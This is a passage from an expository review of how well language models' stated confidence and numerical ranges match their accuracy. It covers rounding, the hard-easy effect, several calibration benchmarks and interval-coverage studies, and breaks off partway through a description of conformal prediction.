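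Dai and Wang attribute the clustering to the frequency of round numbers in training text, a reasonable hypothesis that they did not test. In support, they examined the probabilities of numerical tokens in Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. Multiples of five held 92.4% and 94.1% of the probability on the 0–100 scale, and 67.3% and 69.8% on the 0–20 scale. These probabilities closely tracked the numbers that the models wrote, with correlations above 0.9. But a model that always writes its most likely token must largely follow its token probabilities, so the correlation is weak evidence of where the preference came from. The paper also does not make clear how they identified multiples of five from a single token for Qwen, which generates "95" as a "9" and then a "5".

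With random sampling at a temperature of 1, which lets the model choose less likely tokens, 88.1% of GPT-5.2's reports were still multiples of five. The advantage of the 0–20 scale did not change when the prompt asked the model to act as a calibrated forecaster. All the questions had short, checkable answers, so the 0–20 scale has not been tested on longer, more open-ended work.

### What rounding costs

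Rounding itself does very little damage. Consider a perfectly calibrated forecaster who rounds each probability $p$ to the nearest multiple of a step $w$ and states the result, $q$. Rounding adds only the squared error $(q-p)^2$ to the expected Brier score. The error, $e=q-p$, lies between $-w/2$ and $w/2$. If it is spread evenly over that interval, the average cost is

$$\frac{1}{w}\int_{-w/2}^{w/2}e^2\,de=\frac{w^2}{12}$$

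The penalty is about 0.0002 for five-point steps ($w=0.05$) and about 0.0008 for ten-point steps. The errors may not be evenly spread in practice, but with five-point steps no error exceeds 2.5 points, so the penalty cannot exceed about 0.0006 per answer.

Overconfidence worsens the expected score far more than rounding does. Stating 100% confidence in an answer that has a 79% chance of being right adds 0.21², or 0.044, to the expected score, about 200 times the average increase from rounding to multiples of five.

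Using only a few values can also cause a large loss, which the same formula can measure. Suppose a model's true chances of being right are spread evenly between 50% and 100%. If it states 75% every time, it is in effect rounding with a step of 0.5, and the loss is 0.25/12, or about 0.021. If it states 95% every time, its average is also off by 20 points, which adds 0.04 and brings the loss to about 0.061. Rounding to multiples of five would have caused little loss if the model had used more of them.

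Five-point steps are too coarse near the ends of the scale when errors have serious consequences. Rounding a true probability of 98% to 100% worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0004. But someone deciding whether to check a thousand such answers would expect no errors instead of twenty. Scores based on the logarithm of the stated probability give an infinite penalty for a wrong answer at 100%.

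A round 95% doesn't show that a model is guessing or that it lacks finer information about its uncertainty. People also round their confidences, and models do so in LifeEval, where the correct probabilities are rarely round. A figure of 94.7% would be no better founded, since it takes thousands of graded answers to tell even 94% from 95%. If a model states 95% for half of its answers, a user can't use that number to rank those answers against each other. Whether 95% is too high depends on how many of them are right.

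## Overconfidence when models answer questions

Researchers usually find that language models report more confidence than their accuracy justifies. The gap varies widely with the model and the difficulty of the questions, and on easy questions reported confidence is often lower than accuracy. Psychologists have used "overconfidence" for three different errors, so it also matters which one is meant.

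### Three forms of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three kinds of overconfidence. *Overestimation* is thinking that one's own performance is better than it is. A student overestimates her score if she believes she got five of ten quiz questions right when she got three. *Overplacement* is an exaggerated belief that one is better than others, as when she guesses that she came top but half the class beat her. *Overprecision* is being too sure that a belief or estimate is accurate. Researchers usually test it by asking people to estimate a number, such as the length of the Nile, and to give a range they are 90% sure contains it. These ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

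Overestimation and overplacement tend to occur on opposite kinds of tasks. On hard tasks, people overestimate their own scores but believe they are worse than others. In one experiment that Moore and Healy cite, students put their chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native vegetation of the Amazon at 6% on average. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026) found that people differ reliably in each form of overconfidence and that the forms share a common core. Both findings can hold because some people can be more confident than others on every task, while the task determines whether most people err upward or downward.

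Studies of language models mostly collect one confidence rating per question, which is not enough to separate overestimation from overprecision. Suppose a model answers that absinthe is a liqueur, not a precious stone, and states 95% confidence when its true chance of being right is 80%. The 15-point gap is both overestimation, because the model puts its chance of success too high, and overprecision, because it is too certain of its belief about absinthe.

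Distinguishing overestimation from excessive certainty requires a question on which a model can show one without the other, such as an estimate of its score on a whole test. A model that got 70 of 100 questions right but gives a 90% range of 58 to 62 has underestimated its score and is far too sure of its estimate.

There is little evidence on overplacement in models. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) asked Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o to answer as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. The models' stated confidence followed stereotypes about these roles. This shows how models portray other people, not whether they believe they outperform them. The Social Science Prediction Platform's *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models* describes a more direct test by Moore. People and models guessed how others had answered survey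 questions, then estimated their own scores and those of others, so one task yields all three measures. The platform accepted forecasts of the outcome until November 30, 2026.

### Eleven models and six sets of questions

Michael and colleagues registered their analyses in advance and tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, a gap of nine points. If every question counts equally, the paper's results by model imply lower averages, about 81% and 72%, but the gap is still nine points.

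The average conceals large differences between question sets. The figures below are means over the eleven models, with gaps calculated before rounding.

| Question set | Task | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law school admission test | 84% | 59% | +25 |
| HaluEval | Rating supplied answers, about half of them false | 69% | 52% | +17 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% | +10 |
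| LifeEval | Predicting a person's age at death | 61% | 53% | +7 |
| SciQ | Science trivia | 91% | 96% | −5 |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension | 82% | 94% | −12 |

Ten of the eleven models that Michael and colleagues tested were underconfident on both SciQ and SAT-EN. The exception was the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B. If they had used only those two datasets, they would have reported that models are underconfident. The nine-point average therefore reflects the mix of questions as much as the models.

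Models also differed from one another on the same questions. OpenAI's o3 was underconfident on all four multiple-choice sets. On SAT-EN, it was right 97.7% of the time but stated 75.6% confidence. Claude Sonnet 4 was badly overconfident on HaluEval, where the prompt presented each supplied answer as the model's own earlier work and asked how likely it was to be correct. Sonnet 4's average estimate was 96% and o3's was 54%, while 52% of the answers were correct.

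### LifeEval

Logic puzzles and science trivia differ in topic and format as well as difficulty, so Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. Models guess a person's age at death, and allowing a wider margin of error makes the same question easier.

For each sex and age $i$, the US Social Security Administration's life tables give $q_i$, the chance that someone who reaches that age will die before the next birthday. If the person is now $a$ years old, the model guesses $g$, and the margin is $r$ years, the chance that the guess succeeds is

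$$P=\sum_{i=g-r}^{g+r} q_i\prod_{j=a}^{i-1}(1-q_j)$$

The product is the chance of surviving from age $a$ to age $i$, and $q_i$ is the chance of then dying at that age. For example, suppose a woman has reached 98 and the chances of death at 98, 99 and 100 are 30%, 32% and 35% (invented figures). A guess that she will die at 99, give or take a year, has a probability of 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.32 + 0.70 × 0.68 × 0.35, or about 69%, of being right. A stated confidence of 90% is therefore 21 points too high.

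The models were good at guessing ages. The best possible guesses would succeed 56.8% of the time on average, and ten of the eleven models reached at least 53%. Their confidence was less accurate and rose too little as the allowed margin of error widened. With a one-year margin, they stated 34.2% confidence on average when the true probability of success was 9.6%. With a twenty-year margin, they stated 80.5% when it was 92.0%.

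Reasoning models did much better than the models that Michael and colleagues classed as chat models.

| LifeEval result | Reasoning models (5) | Chat models (6) |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of success | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Mean stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Increase in overconfidence with difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |
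| Confidences that are multiples of 5% | 61.1% | 91.4% |

A regression slope measures how much overconfidence increases with difficulty. The slope is near 0 if confidence falls as much as the chance of success does, and near 1 if confidence stays the same regardless of difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence, which averaged 80%, hardly changed with the margin. DeepSeek-R1 had a slope of 0.05.

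Rounding confidence levels was not the main cause of the difference in calibration between reasoning and chat models. Claude Sonnet 4, a reasoning model, stated its confidence as a multiple of 5% for 98.8% of its answers, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.063, lower than any chat model's. Gemini 2.5 Pro used multiples of 5% for only 18% of its answers and had the lowest ECE, 0.025.

Memorized life tables may explain part of the advantage. Michael and colleagues had a language model check the written reasoning for signs that a response drew on specific table values. It found strong evidence in 71.5% of DeepSeek-R1's responses, 71.0% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 50.1% of o3's. The two Claude reasoning models allow a cleaner comparison, because no more than 0.3% of their responses showed such evidence. Their ECEs were 0.040 and 0.063, compared with 0.085 for GPT-4o, the best chat model.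 So reasoning models kept an advantage without the tables, though a smaller one than the overall averages suggest.

The comparison still does not isolate the effect of reasoning. The two groups also differ in age, size and developer, and the labels are only a rough guide to how much a model worked through a problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash, labeled a "chat" model, answered 96.5% of the logic puzzles correctly, while the two Claude models labeled "reasoning" answered fewer than half correctly.

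### The hard-easy effect

LifeEval reproduces the *hard-easy effect*, which Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described in people in 1977. Overconfidence grows as tasks get harder and turns into underconfidence on easy ones. Xu and colleagues found that their three models' confidence was even less sensitive to difficulty than people's.

The effect can occur in a perfectly calibrated model. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy for a model and half are hard, and it gets 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right. The model judges whether each question is easy or hard, and is correct three times in four. Among the questions it judges easy, its accuracy is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%. Among those it judges hard, its accuracy is 60%. If the model states 80% confidence for the first group and 60% for the second, both numbers match its accuracy.

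A researcher who sorts the same answers by their true difficulty gets a different picture.

| Questions | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 75% | −15 |
| Hard | 50% | 65% | +15 |
| All | 70% | 70% | 0 |

This is *regression to the mean*. Because the signal is unreliable, the best confidence lies between the overall average and the level the signal would justify if it were perfect. A researcher who tested only the hard questions would report 15 points of overconfidence even if the model was using its information as well as possible. Michael and colleagues regard regression as the simplest explanation of the hard-easy effect, so they attribute part of the average overconfidence they found to hard test items.

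Moore and Healy's general version also explains why overestimation and overplacement go in opposite directions. After a quiz, a person's best estimate of her score combines what she expected beforehand, $m$, with her impression of how it went, $y$:

$$\text{estimate}=w\,m+(1-w)\,y$$

The weight $w$ is larger when her impression is less reliable. Suppose she expected 5 out of 10, her weight is 0.4, and her impression is accurate on average. If she really scored 9, her estimate averages 7.4, which is too low. If she scored 2, it averages 3.2, which is too high. She knows even less about how others did, so her estimate of their scores stays closer to 5. If they also scored 2 on the hard quiz and her weight for them is 0.7, her estimate of their scores averages 4.1. She therefore overestimates her own score but believes she did worse than they did.

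Because confidence can only range from 0% to 100%, a model that is right 97% of the time can be overconfident by at most 3 points on average, and one that is right 10% of the time can be underconfident by at most 10 points.

### Overconfidence that regression does not explain

Each LifeEval question states the margin, so a model can tell how hard the question is. The models' guesses were close to the best possible, which shows that they had a reasonable idea of when people die. A model that hardly lowers its confidence when the margin shrinks from twenty years to one is therefore failing to use information it has. The reasoning models did better, so this failure is not common to all language models.

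The average gap is weaker evidence because a model's expectation could be right for the questions people normally ask but too high for a difficult benchmark. In the example above, the model that is perfectly calibrated on the whole test would be overconfident on a new test of hard questions. The chat models' 14-point excess on LifeEval looks like a real upward bias, since regression toward a correct expectation leaves average confidence equal to average accuracy, but their expectation may be correct for more ordinary questions. A claim that a model is "overconfident by nine points" needs to specify the questions.

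Regression pulls confidence toward the middle of the scale, so it cannot explain why a model states near-certainty when it is often wrong. On BoolQ, both Gemini 2.5 models stated 99% confidence on average and were right about 85% of the time. If a model states 100% and some of those answers are wrong, changing the mixture of questions can make that 100% correct only if it removes every error.

Such errors may persist because a model can lack relevant facts without any indication that they are missing. Michael and colleagues call these facts "unknown unknowns". In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on factual multiple-choice questions before answering. The learned confidence tracked accuracy on questions close to the training data, but in other domains it tracked consistency, or how strongly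 the model's answers concentrated on one option. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time in those domains would therefore report high confidence.

### ConfidenceBench

ConfidenceBench, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues released in July 2026, tests newer models. It has 50 questions in each of four categories: spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, looking up words in well-known books, and facts meant to be unknowable, such as the color of the kiosk in Madrid. Fifteen models answered all 200 questions three times.

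The last column below gives the Brier score of a constant forecast at each model's own accuracy, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5 (standard effort) | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
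| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasize that five of the fifteen models did worse than 0.1875, the score of someone who picks among four options at random and states 25% each time. That standard is misleading for a model that knows more than a random guesser. The guesser gets a fairly good score because it is usually wrong and expects to be. A model that is right 55% of the time and always states 55% is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.2475, which would count as worse than random. Compared with a constant forecast at their own accuracy, only Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1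 Flash-Lite clearly fail, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is about level.

Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial and word-lookup questions, and nearly all its confidences were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%. Claude Opus 4.6, given the same questions and prompt, was underconfident in all four categories, so asking a language model for a percentage does not always produce overconfidence.

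#### Model size and reasoning effort

In every family, the larger model of a generation had the better Brier score. ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that size predicts calibration, but the Brier score also improves with accuracy. By ECE, Claude Opus 4.5 was worse calibrated than the smaller Sonnet 4.5 (0.141 against 0.110), and Gemini 2.5 Pro was slightly worse than Flash. Their better Brier scores must come from knowing more answers or from better distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones.

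The three versions of GPT-5 differ only in how much reasoning the model does, so comparing them is a better test of reasoning's effect than the comparison in LifeEval. The Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard effort and 0.121 at high effort. The low-effort score typically varied by 0.016 from one run to the next. Some reasoning may therefore have helped a little, but reasoning beyond the standard amount did not.

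The benefit seems to depend on the task. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found that training on worked solutions and then reinforcement learning each made stated confidence more accurate on reasoning problems. On factual questions, small reasoning models answered "I don't know" significantly less often. Thinking longer about a half-remembered date may only produce reasons to believe it, without exposing a mistake as working through a proof can.

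#### Limits of the benchmark

The answers to the "unknowable" questions could be guessed to some extent. Strong models stated about 25% confidence on them but were right far more often than one time in four, while the human volunteer got 28% right. A multiple-choice question can give away its answer, for instance if the wrong options its author invents sound less natural than the right one. The models' underconfidence is real, but the prompt encouraged it by explaining that 25 means guessing randomly among four options. These questions provide little evidence about how a model handles facts it cannot know.

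The human comparison relies on a single volunteer, whose Brier score of 0.105 differs from the best models' by less than the typical variation between runs. One person wrote all the questions, and the developers have not released them, which helps keep them out of training data but prevents outsiders from checking for faulty ones. The benchmark replaces a refusal with a random answer at 25% confidence, so a model that refuses questions it would have missed avoids the penalty for being confidently wrong. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the time, mostly on word-lookup questions, where several models objected to reproducing copyrighted text.

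### Newer and more capable models

Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, report that weaker models are more overconfident. The title refers to the idea that the least competent people overrate themselves most. They ran 24,000 trials with four models, one of which, Kimi K2, was right 23.3% of the time but stated 95.7% confidence.

The result is unreliable. Kimi K2 scored 6.6% on a test with four options, where random guessing would give 25%, so the grading probably went wrong. The standard deviations reported for two other models' confidences are also impossible. Claude Haiku 4.5's confidences average 86 on a scale from 0 to 100, so their standard deviation cannot exceed √(86 × 14), or about 35, but the paper reports 41. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the limit is about 7 and the paper reports 16. The pattern also disappears without Kimi K2, because Gemini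 2.5 Pro, the most accurate model, was worse calibrated than Haiku.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, has calibration results for many more models. Scale Labs' leaderboard for the exam gives each model's accuracy and *root-mean-square calibration error*. This measure squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group of answers, averages the squares and takes the square root, so it gives large gaps more weight than ECE does. In late 2026, the highest-ranked model was right 54.8% of the time and had an error of 39 points. The leader in August 2025 was right 25.3% of the time and had an error of 50 points, according to Scale AI.

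Calibration error can fall without models becoming less confident. A model's average confidence cannot exceed its accuracy plus its calibration error, and is close to that sum if the model is about equally overconfident at all confidence levels. The table groups the 53 models for which the late-2026 leaderboard has both accuracy and calibration error.

| Accuracy | Models | Range of calibration errors | Median error | Median of accuracy plus error |
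|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 22 | 69–89 | 81 | 88 |
| 10–20% | 13 | 39–82 | 65 | 83 |
| 20–30% | 7 | 34–72 | 55 | 79 |
| 30–40% | 5 | 42–57 | 47 | 81 |
| Above 40% | 6 | 20–51 | 45 | 92 |

More capable models have smaller errors, but the sum in the last column hardly changes, so most of the improvement could come from models being right more often while stating about the same confidence. One model in the top group is a clear exception. It was right 46.5% of the time with an error of 20, so its average confidence was at most about 67%. The model ranked just below it had nearly the same accuracy, 46.4%, but an error of 51. Such large differences between equally capable models suggest that a model's error depends heavily on how developers train and configure it.

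Reasoning models also differ in how well calibrated they are. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported that the two models, released in April 2025, had significantly lower calibration errors than earlier models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a later model, answered 45.9% of questions correctly and had a calibration error of 50 in February 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*.

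The exam is close to a worst case for calibration. Its organizers accepted only questions that several leading models of the time failed, which guarantees a strong hard-easy effect, above all for models of that generation. Some of the official answers are also wrong. The research organization FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, and the exam's team partly confirmed this. When the official answer is wrong, a model that confidently gives the correct one appears overconfident. Such mistakes could not produce a calibration error of 80 points, but they may account for a noticeable part of an error of 20.

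Calibration figures for the latest models are scarce. The leaderboard lists an accuracy of 46.1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 but doesn't list its calibration error, and developers seldom publish calibration figures themselves. A related test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, covers the latest models. It consists of factual questions that models may decline to answer. A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and declining leaves the score unchanged. The test also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not get right.

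Claude Fable 5.2 led in late 2026, with 79% of the questions right and a net score of 67. It must therefore have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, or 57% of those it did not get right. On an earlier edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, GPT-5.5 got 57% right and had a net score of 20, which implies that it gave wrong answers to 86% of the questions it did not get right. The same calculation gives 73% for Claude Fable 5.1, using figures that Artificial Analysis published later. The newest edition has harder questions, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but the leading models seem to be getting better at declining to answer when they don't know.

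A model does not need much knowledge to decline, though, and one that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The lowest rate on the newest edition was 4%, for two Gemini 4 models, but a model with only 1.7 billion parameters came next with 8%. On an earlier edition, a model of about a billion parameters had the lowest rate, 1%.

A high rate does not prove overconfidence either. With these points, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, so a perfectly calibrated model should attempt a question at 60%, even though it will be wrong on about four in ten such questions. Fable 5.2 was right on about 87% of the questions it attempted. The test does not ask for a stated confidence, so it cannot show whether the wrong answers were overconfident. They would be if the model had stated 99% for them, but not if it had stated 60%.

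## Ranges around numerical estimates

A confidence rating is hard to check when the answer is a number. If a model estimates with 90% confidence that 50,000 vehicles cross a bridge each day, someone still has to decide how close the estimate must be to count as right. A range such as 40,000 to 60,000 sets that margin in advance, since it either contains the true figure or doesn't. A model's 90% ranges should contain the true figure nine times in ten.

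The person asking for a range can also set its confidence level. Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) chose ranges partly for this reason in *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*. They argue that models learn to follow instructions, so an instruction to be 90% sure suits their training better than a request to report their own confidence.

### Coverage, sharpness and the Winkler score

A model is overprecise if its *coverage*, the share of its ranges that contain the true value, is well below the requested level. In small samples, coverage can differ from that level by chance. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 ranges at the 90% level, usually between 84 and 96 of them will contain the true value.

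Coverage is easy to game. A model could reach exactly 90% by giving an absurdly wide range nine times and an impossible one the tenth. Forecasters therefore also look at *sharpness*, the narrowness of the ranges. The statistician Robert Winkler published a score in 1972 that combines the two. For a range from $L$ to $U$ and an allowed miss rate $\alpha$ (0.1 for a 90% range), it is

$$S=(U-L)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\,d$$

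where $d$ is the distance from the truth to the nearer end of the range, or zero if the truth lies inside. Lower is better. Suppose the truth is 8. A 90% range of 4 to 6 is 2 wide and misses by 2, so it scores 2 + 20 × 2 = 42. A range of 3 to 9 contains the truth and scores only its width, 6. A range of 0 to 100 also contains the truth but scores 100.

The Winkler score is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score. Raising the upper end of a 90% range by a small amount $\delta$ adds $\delta$ to the score for the extra width, but reduces the penalty by $20\delta$ if the truth lies above the range. This lowers the expected score as long as the truth has more than a 1 in 20 chance of lying above the range. The same holds at the lower end, so the best range leaves a 5% chance on each side. For a 99% range the multiplier is 200, and the best range leaves 0.5% on each side.

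When answers range from single digits to billions, the largest quantities would dominate an average score. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) avoids this by applying the formula to logarithms, so that "1 to 2" counts as equally wide as "1 million to 2 million".

### Small and older models

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduced FermiEval, a set of Science Olympiad questions that call for rough estimates, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (about $10^{13}$). All the answers are powers of ten, and the model gives two whole-number exponents as the ends of its range. The main test used 500 questions and three small commercial models: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a Grok model. On average, their 99% ranges contained the answer about 65% of the time.

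GPT-4o mini's ranges contained the true value 63% of the time when the prompt asked for 90% ranges, 59% when it asked for 95% ranges and 64% when it asked for 99% ranges. Each figure has a sampling error of about 2 percentage points, so asking for more confidence made no clear difference. A calibrated model's 99% ranges would miss the true value a tenth as often as its 90% ranges.

Bahaj and colleagues found the same flat pattern over a wider span of confidence levels. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini for ranges on thousands of questions with numerical answers, drawn from company finance, medicine and the general-knowledge test MMLU. The table gives GPT-4o mini's coverage when the prompt didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning.

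| Requested level | Finance | Medicine | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17% | 60% | 69% |
| 70% | 16% | 60% | 68% |
| 80% | 18% | 61% | 68% |
| 90% | 19% | 60% | 68% |
| 95% | 21% | 60% | 67% |

On MMLU, the ranges were too wide for a 60% level and too narrow for a 95% level. Testing only 60% ranges would have made the model look underconfident.

Bahaj and colleagues also report almost no correlation between the width of a range and the requested confidence. This is weaker evidence than the flat coverage, because the MMLU answers ran from −128 to nearly 10 trillion, and such differences in scale between questions would hide a good deal of widening within each question.

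### Frontier models in 2026

Newer models do widen their ranges when asked for higher confidence. Qin and Andriushchenko tested eleven models on 1,000 questions about quantities in the news between September 2025 and January 2026, such as the year's shortfall in silver supply. The models could search an archive of earlier articles. Their 90% ranges contained the correct answer from 61.5% of the time for DeepSeek v3.2 to 79.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. In a version with background information but no search, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave wider ranges as the requested level rose from 80% to 95%, but the share of correct answers inside those ranges fell further below the requested level.

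When the prompt didn't mention a confidence level, GPT-5.4's coverage fell to 68.2%, so a user who asks only for "a range" can't assume it is a 90% range. Most models' coverage also dropped as answers got larger, from more than 80% for true values between 1 and 10 to less than 65% for those above 100,000. More reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73% but did little for GPT-5.1.

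Some of these questions required little forecasting. One asked how much annual climate finance developed countries had agreed to provide by 2035, a figure governments settled in November 2024. Coverage may be lower than the averages for quantities that nobody yet knows.

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) obtained far worse results in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*. They asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 95% ranges around 400 statistics on health, personality and jobs. Coverage was between 9% and 44%. Larger models did better, with 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 against 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Ambiguous wording may explain part of the shortfall. One sample question is about the percentage of people from Germany who are "extremely high in Conscientiousness", but it does not define "extremely high", so a model that uses the wrong cutoff can miss even if it has learned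 the data well. Most of the unusable responses were refusals or requests for clarification, which seem reasonable for such a question.

Agents that calculate their ranges from data are also overconfident, like the models in these two studies, which mostly judged how wide a range should be. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gave twelve models invented datasets and asked about causes and effects, such as how much irrigation raises soil erosion. Hidden equations had generated the data, so the true effects were known. The models wrote and ran their own analysis code. Their 95% ranges contained the true value less than 95% of the time on both the realistic and the hard version of the test. GPT-6 Astra was the best at recognizing when a question could not be answered from the data, but it came fourth on the hard version because its ranges were poor.

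In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked older models such as GPT-4o and o4-mini for full probability distributions instead of ranges. The models were overconfident about company finance and health statistics but underconfident about the job market.

### Comparison with people

Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa began the classic study of people's ranges in the late 1960s and published it in 1982. Participants gave ranges that should have missed the truth 2% of the time but missed it roughly 40% of the time. Feedback and practice reduced the misses to around 20%, still ten times the intended rate.

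The best 2026 models seem to do better than that, and better than the people in Moore and Healy's account, whose 90% ranges contained the truth less than half the time. But the questions were different, and the models could search for information. A fair comparison would require giving people and models the same questions and sources.

Seeing other people's estimates tends to improve people's ranges. Bahaj and colleagues tried something similar with GPT-4o mini by showing it several of its own earlier ranges, presented as the answers of a group of people, and asking for a better one. Average coverage on MMLU fell from 68% to 59%. Because the model saw only its own ranges, the result doesn't show whether other people's estimates would help it.

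### The truncated-distribution theory

Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model has inferred a sensible probability distribution for the answer but uses only a slice of it in any one response. They call this a *perception tunnel*. The slice holds a fixed share $\beta$ of the total probability, and its position varies randomly between responses. The model treats the slice as if it were the whole distribution.

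Suppose $\beta$ is 0.65 and a user requests a 99% range. The model reports the middle 99% of its slice, which is 0.99 × 0.65, or 64%, of the full distribution. If the full distribution is well calibrated, coverage is

$$(1-\alpha)\,\beta$$

so no request can push it above $\beta$. With $\beta=0.65$, the theory predicts coverage of 0.585, 0.62 and 0.64 at the 90%, 95% and 99% levels. GPT-4o mini's actual figures were 0.63, 0.59 and 0.64, a rough fit.

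The theory also predicts that repeating the question many times will recover the missing tails. With $\beta=0.6$ and a 90% range, the lower end of the model's range is equally likely to fall anywhere between the 3rd and 43rd percentiles of the full distribution. Five percent of the way from 3 to 43 is 5, so the 5th percentile of all the lower ends is the correct lower end. Similarly, the 95th percentile of all the upper ends is the correct upper end. Epstein and colleagues prove that this holds for any $\beta$.

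Neither prediction fits the experiments by Bahaj and colleagues well. On MMLU, the 95% ranges contained the answer 67% of the time, which implies a $\beta$ of about 0.71. The 60% ranges should then have contained the answer about 42% of the time, but they contained it 69% of the time.

On the finance questions, coverage of 21% at the 95% level implies a $\beta$ of about 0.22. Bahaj and colleagues merged three ranges for each question into one that ran from the lowest lower end to the highest upper end. The positions of three random slices differ on average by 0.39 here, half the available room, so under the theory, merging should have raised coverage to about 0.21 + 0.39, or 60%. Coverage did rise, as it must when ranges get wider, but only to 36%.

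A looser version of the theory has some support. Epstein and colleagues also built ranges from the token probabilities that GPT-4o mini gave to possible exponents, starting with the most likely and adding more until they reached the requested level. These ranges covered 85%, 89% and 90% of answers at the three levels, so the token probabilities reflected more uncertainty than the model's written ranges did. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026), a probe (a small statistical model that reads a language model's internal activations) predicted how widely the model's own answers would vary. Its 90% ranges contained about 91% of those answers. This result doesn't measure whether the answers were true, but it suggests that a model can have information about its uncertainty that it doesn't use when stating a range.

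### Rival explanations

If a model's whole distribution is in the wrong place, the truth should often lie far outside its ranges, mostly on one side, and repeating the question would help little. This fits the finance result above and some of the health statistics that Hobor and colleagues used, where the models' median estimate was 18.0% and the true median was 40.3%. It also fits FermiEval, where GPT-4o mini's average Winkler score at the 99% level was 238. Each power of ten outside the range adds 200 points to the score, so when its ranges missed, they missed by about three powers of ten on average. A few very large errors could account for much of that average.

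In *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh, Kurapath and Melkote, 2026), eight models predicted how well four algorithms would perform on given datasets. Their ranges contained the true average only 15.9% of the time, compared with 36.5% for ranges drawn at random. Venkatesh et al. emphasize that the models' ranges were 8 to 27 times wider than the statistical uncertainty in the true averages. That comparison proves little, because averaging 100 runs leaves very little uncertainty. A range can be many times wider than that and still be too narrow given the information the model has.

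A second possibility is that a model gives ranges of about the same width whatever confidence level is requested. Coverage would then stay about the same even at low levels, as it did for GPT-4o mini. This can't be the full explanation for the newer models, which widen their ranges when a higher level is requested.

In data analysis, a range can also leave out uncertainty about the choice of method. Leban and colleagues describe a task with a true effect of 0.42, where the estimate depends heavily on how the analyst adjusts for a hidden variable. Claude Opus 4.8 estimated 0.41, 0.20 and 0.82 in three attempts. A range calculated within one attempt reflects the noise in the data under that attempt's assumptions, and can easily omit the possibility that those assumptions are wrong.

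Most misses in that study were less extreme. Leban and colleagues report that about three quarters of the ranges that missed were centered on the true value but too narrow. But their error classification accepts estimates up to 25% off, so some of these ranges may also have been slightly off-center. In one task, the eight leading models' estimates were only about 9% off, yet their ranges missed the true value in every attempt.

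The reasons ranges miss the true value therefore seem to differ by task. Models estimating unfamiliar statistics often start with an inaccurate estimate, while agents analyzing data usually get close to the true value but understate their error.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* can correct ranges without identifying the cause of the errors. It adjusts them using questions with known answers, much as recalibration adjusts single probabilities. With 99 such questions and a 90% target, the version that Epstein and colleagues used works as follows:

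1. Ask the model for a 90% range on each of the 99 questions.
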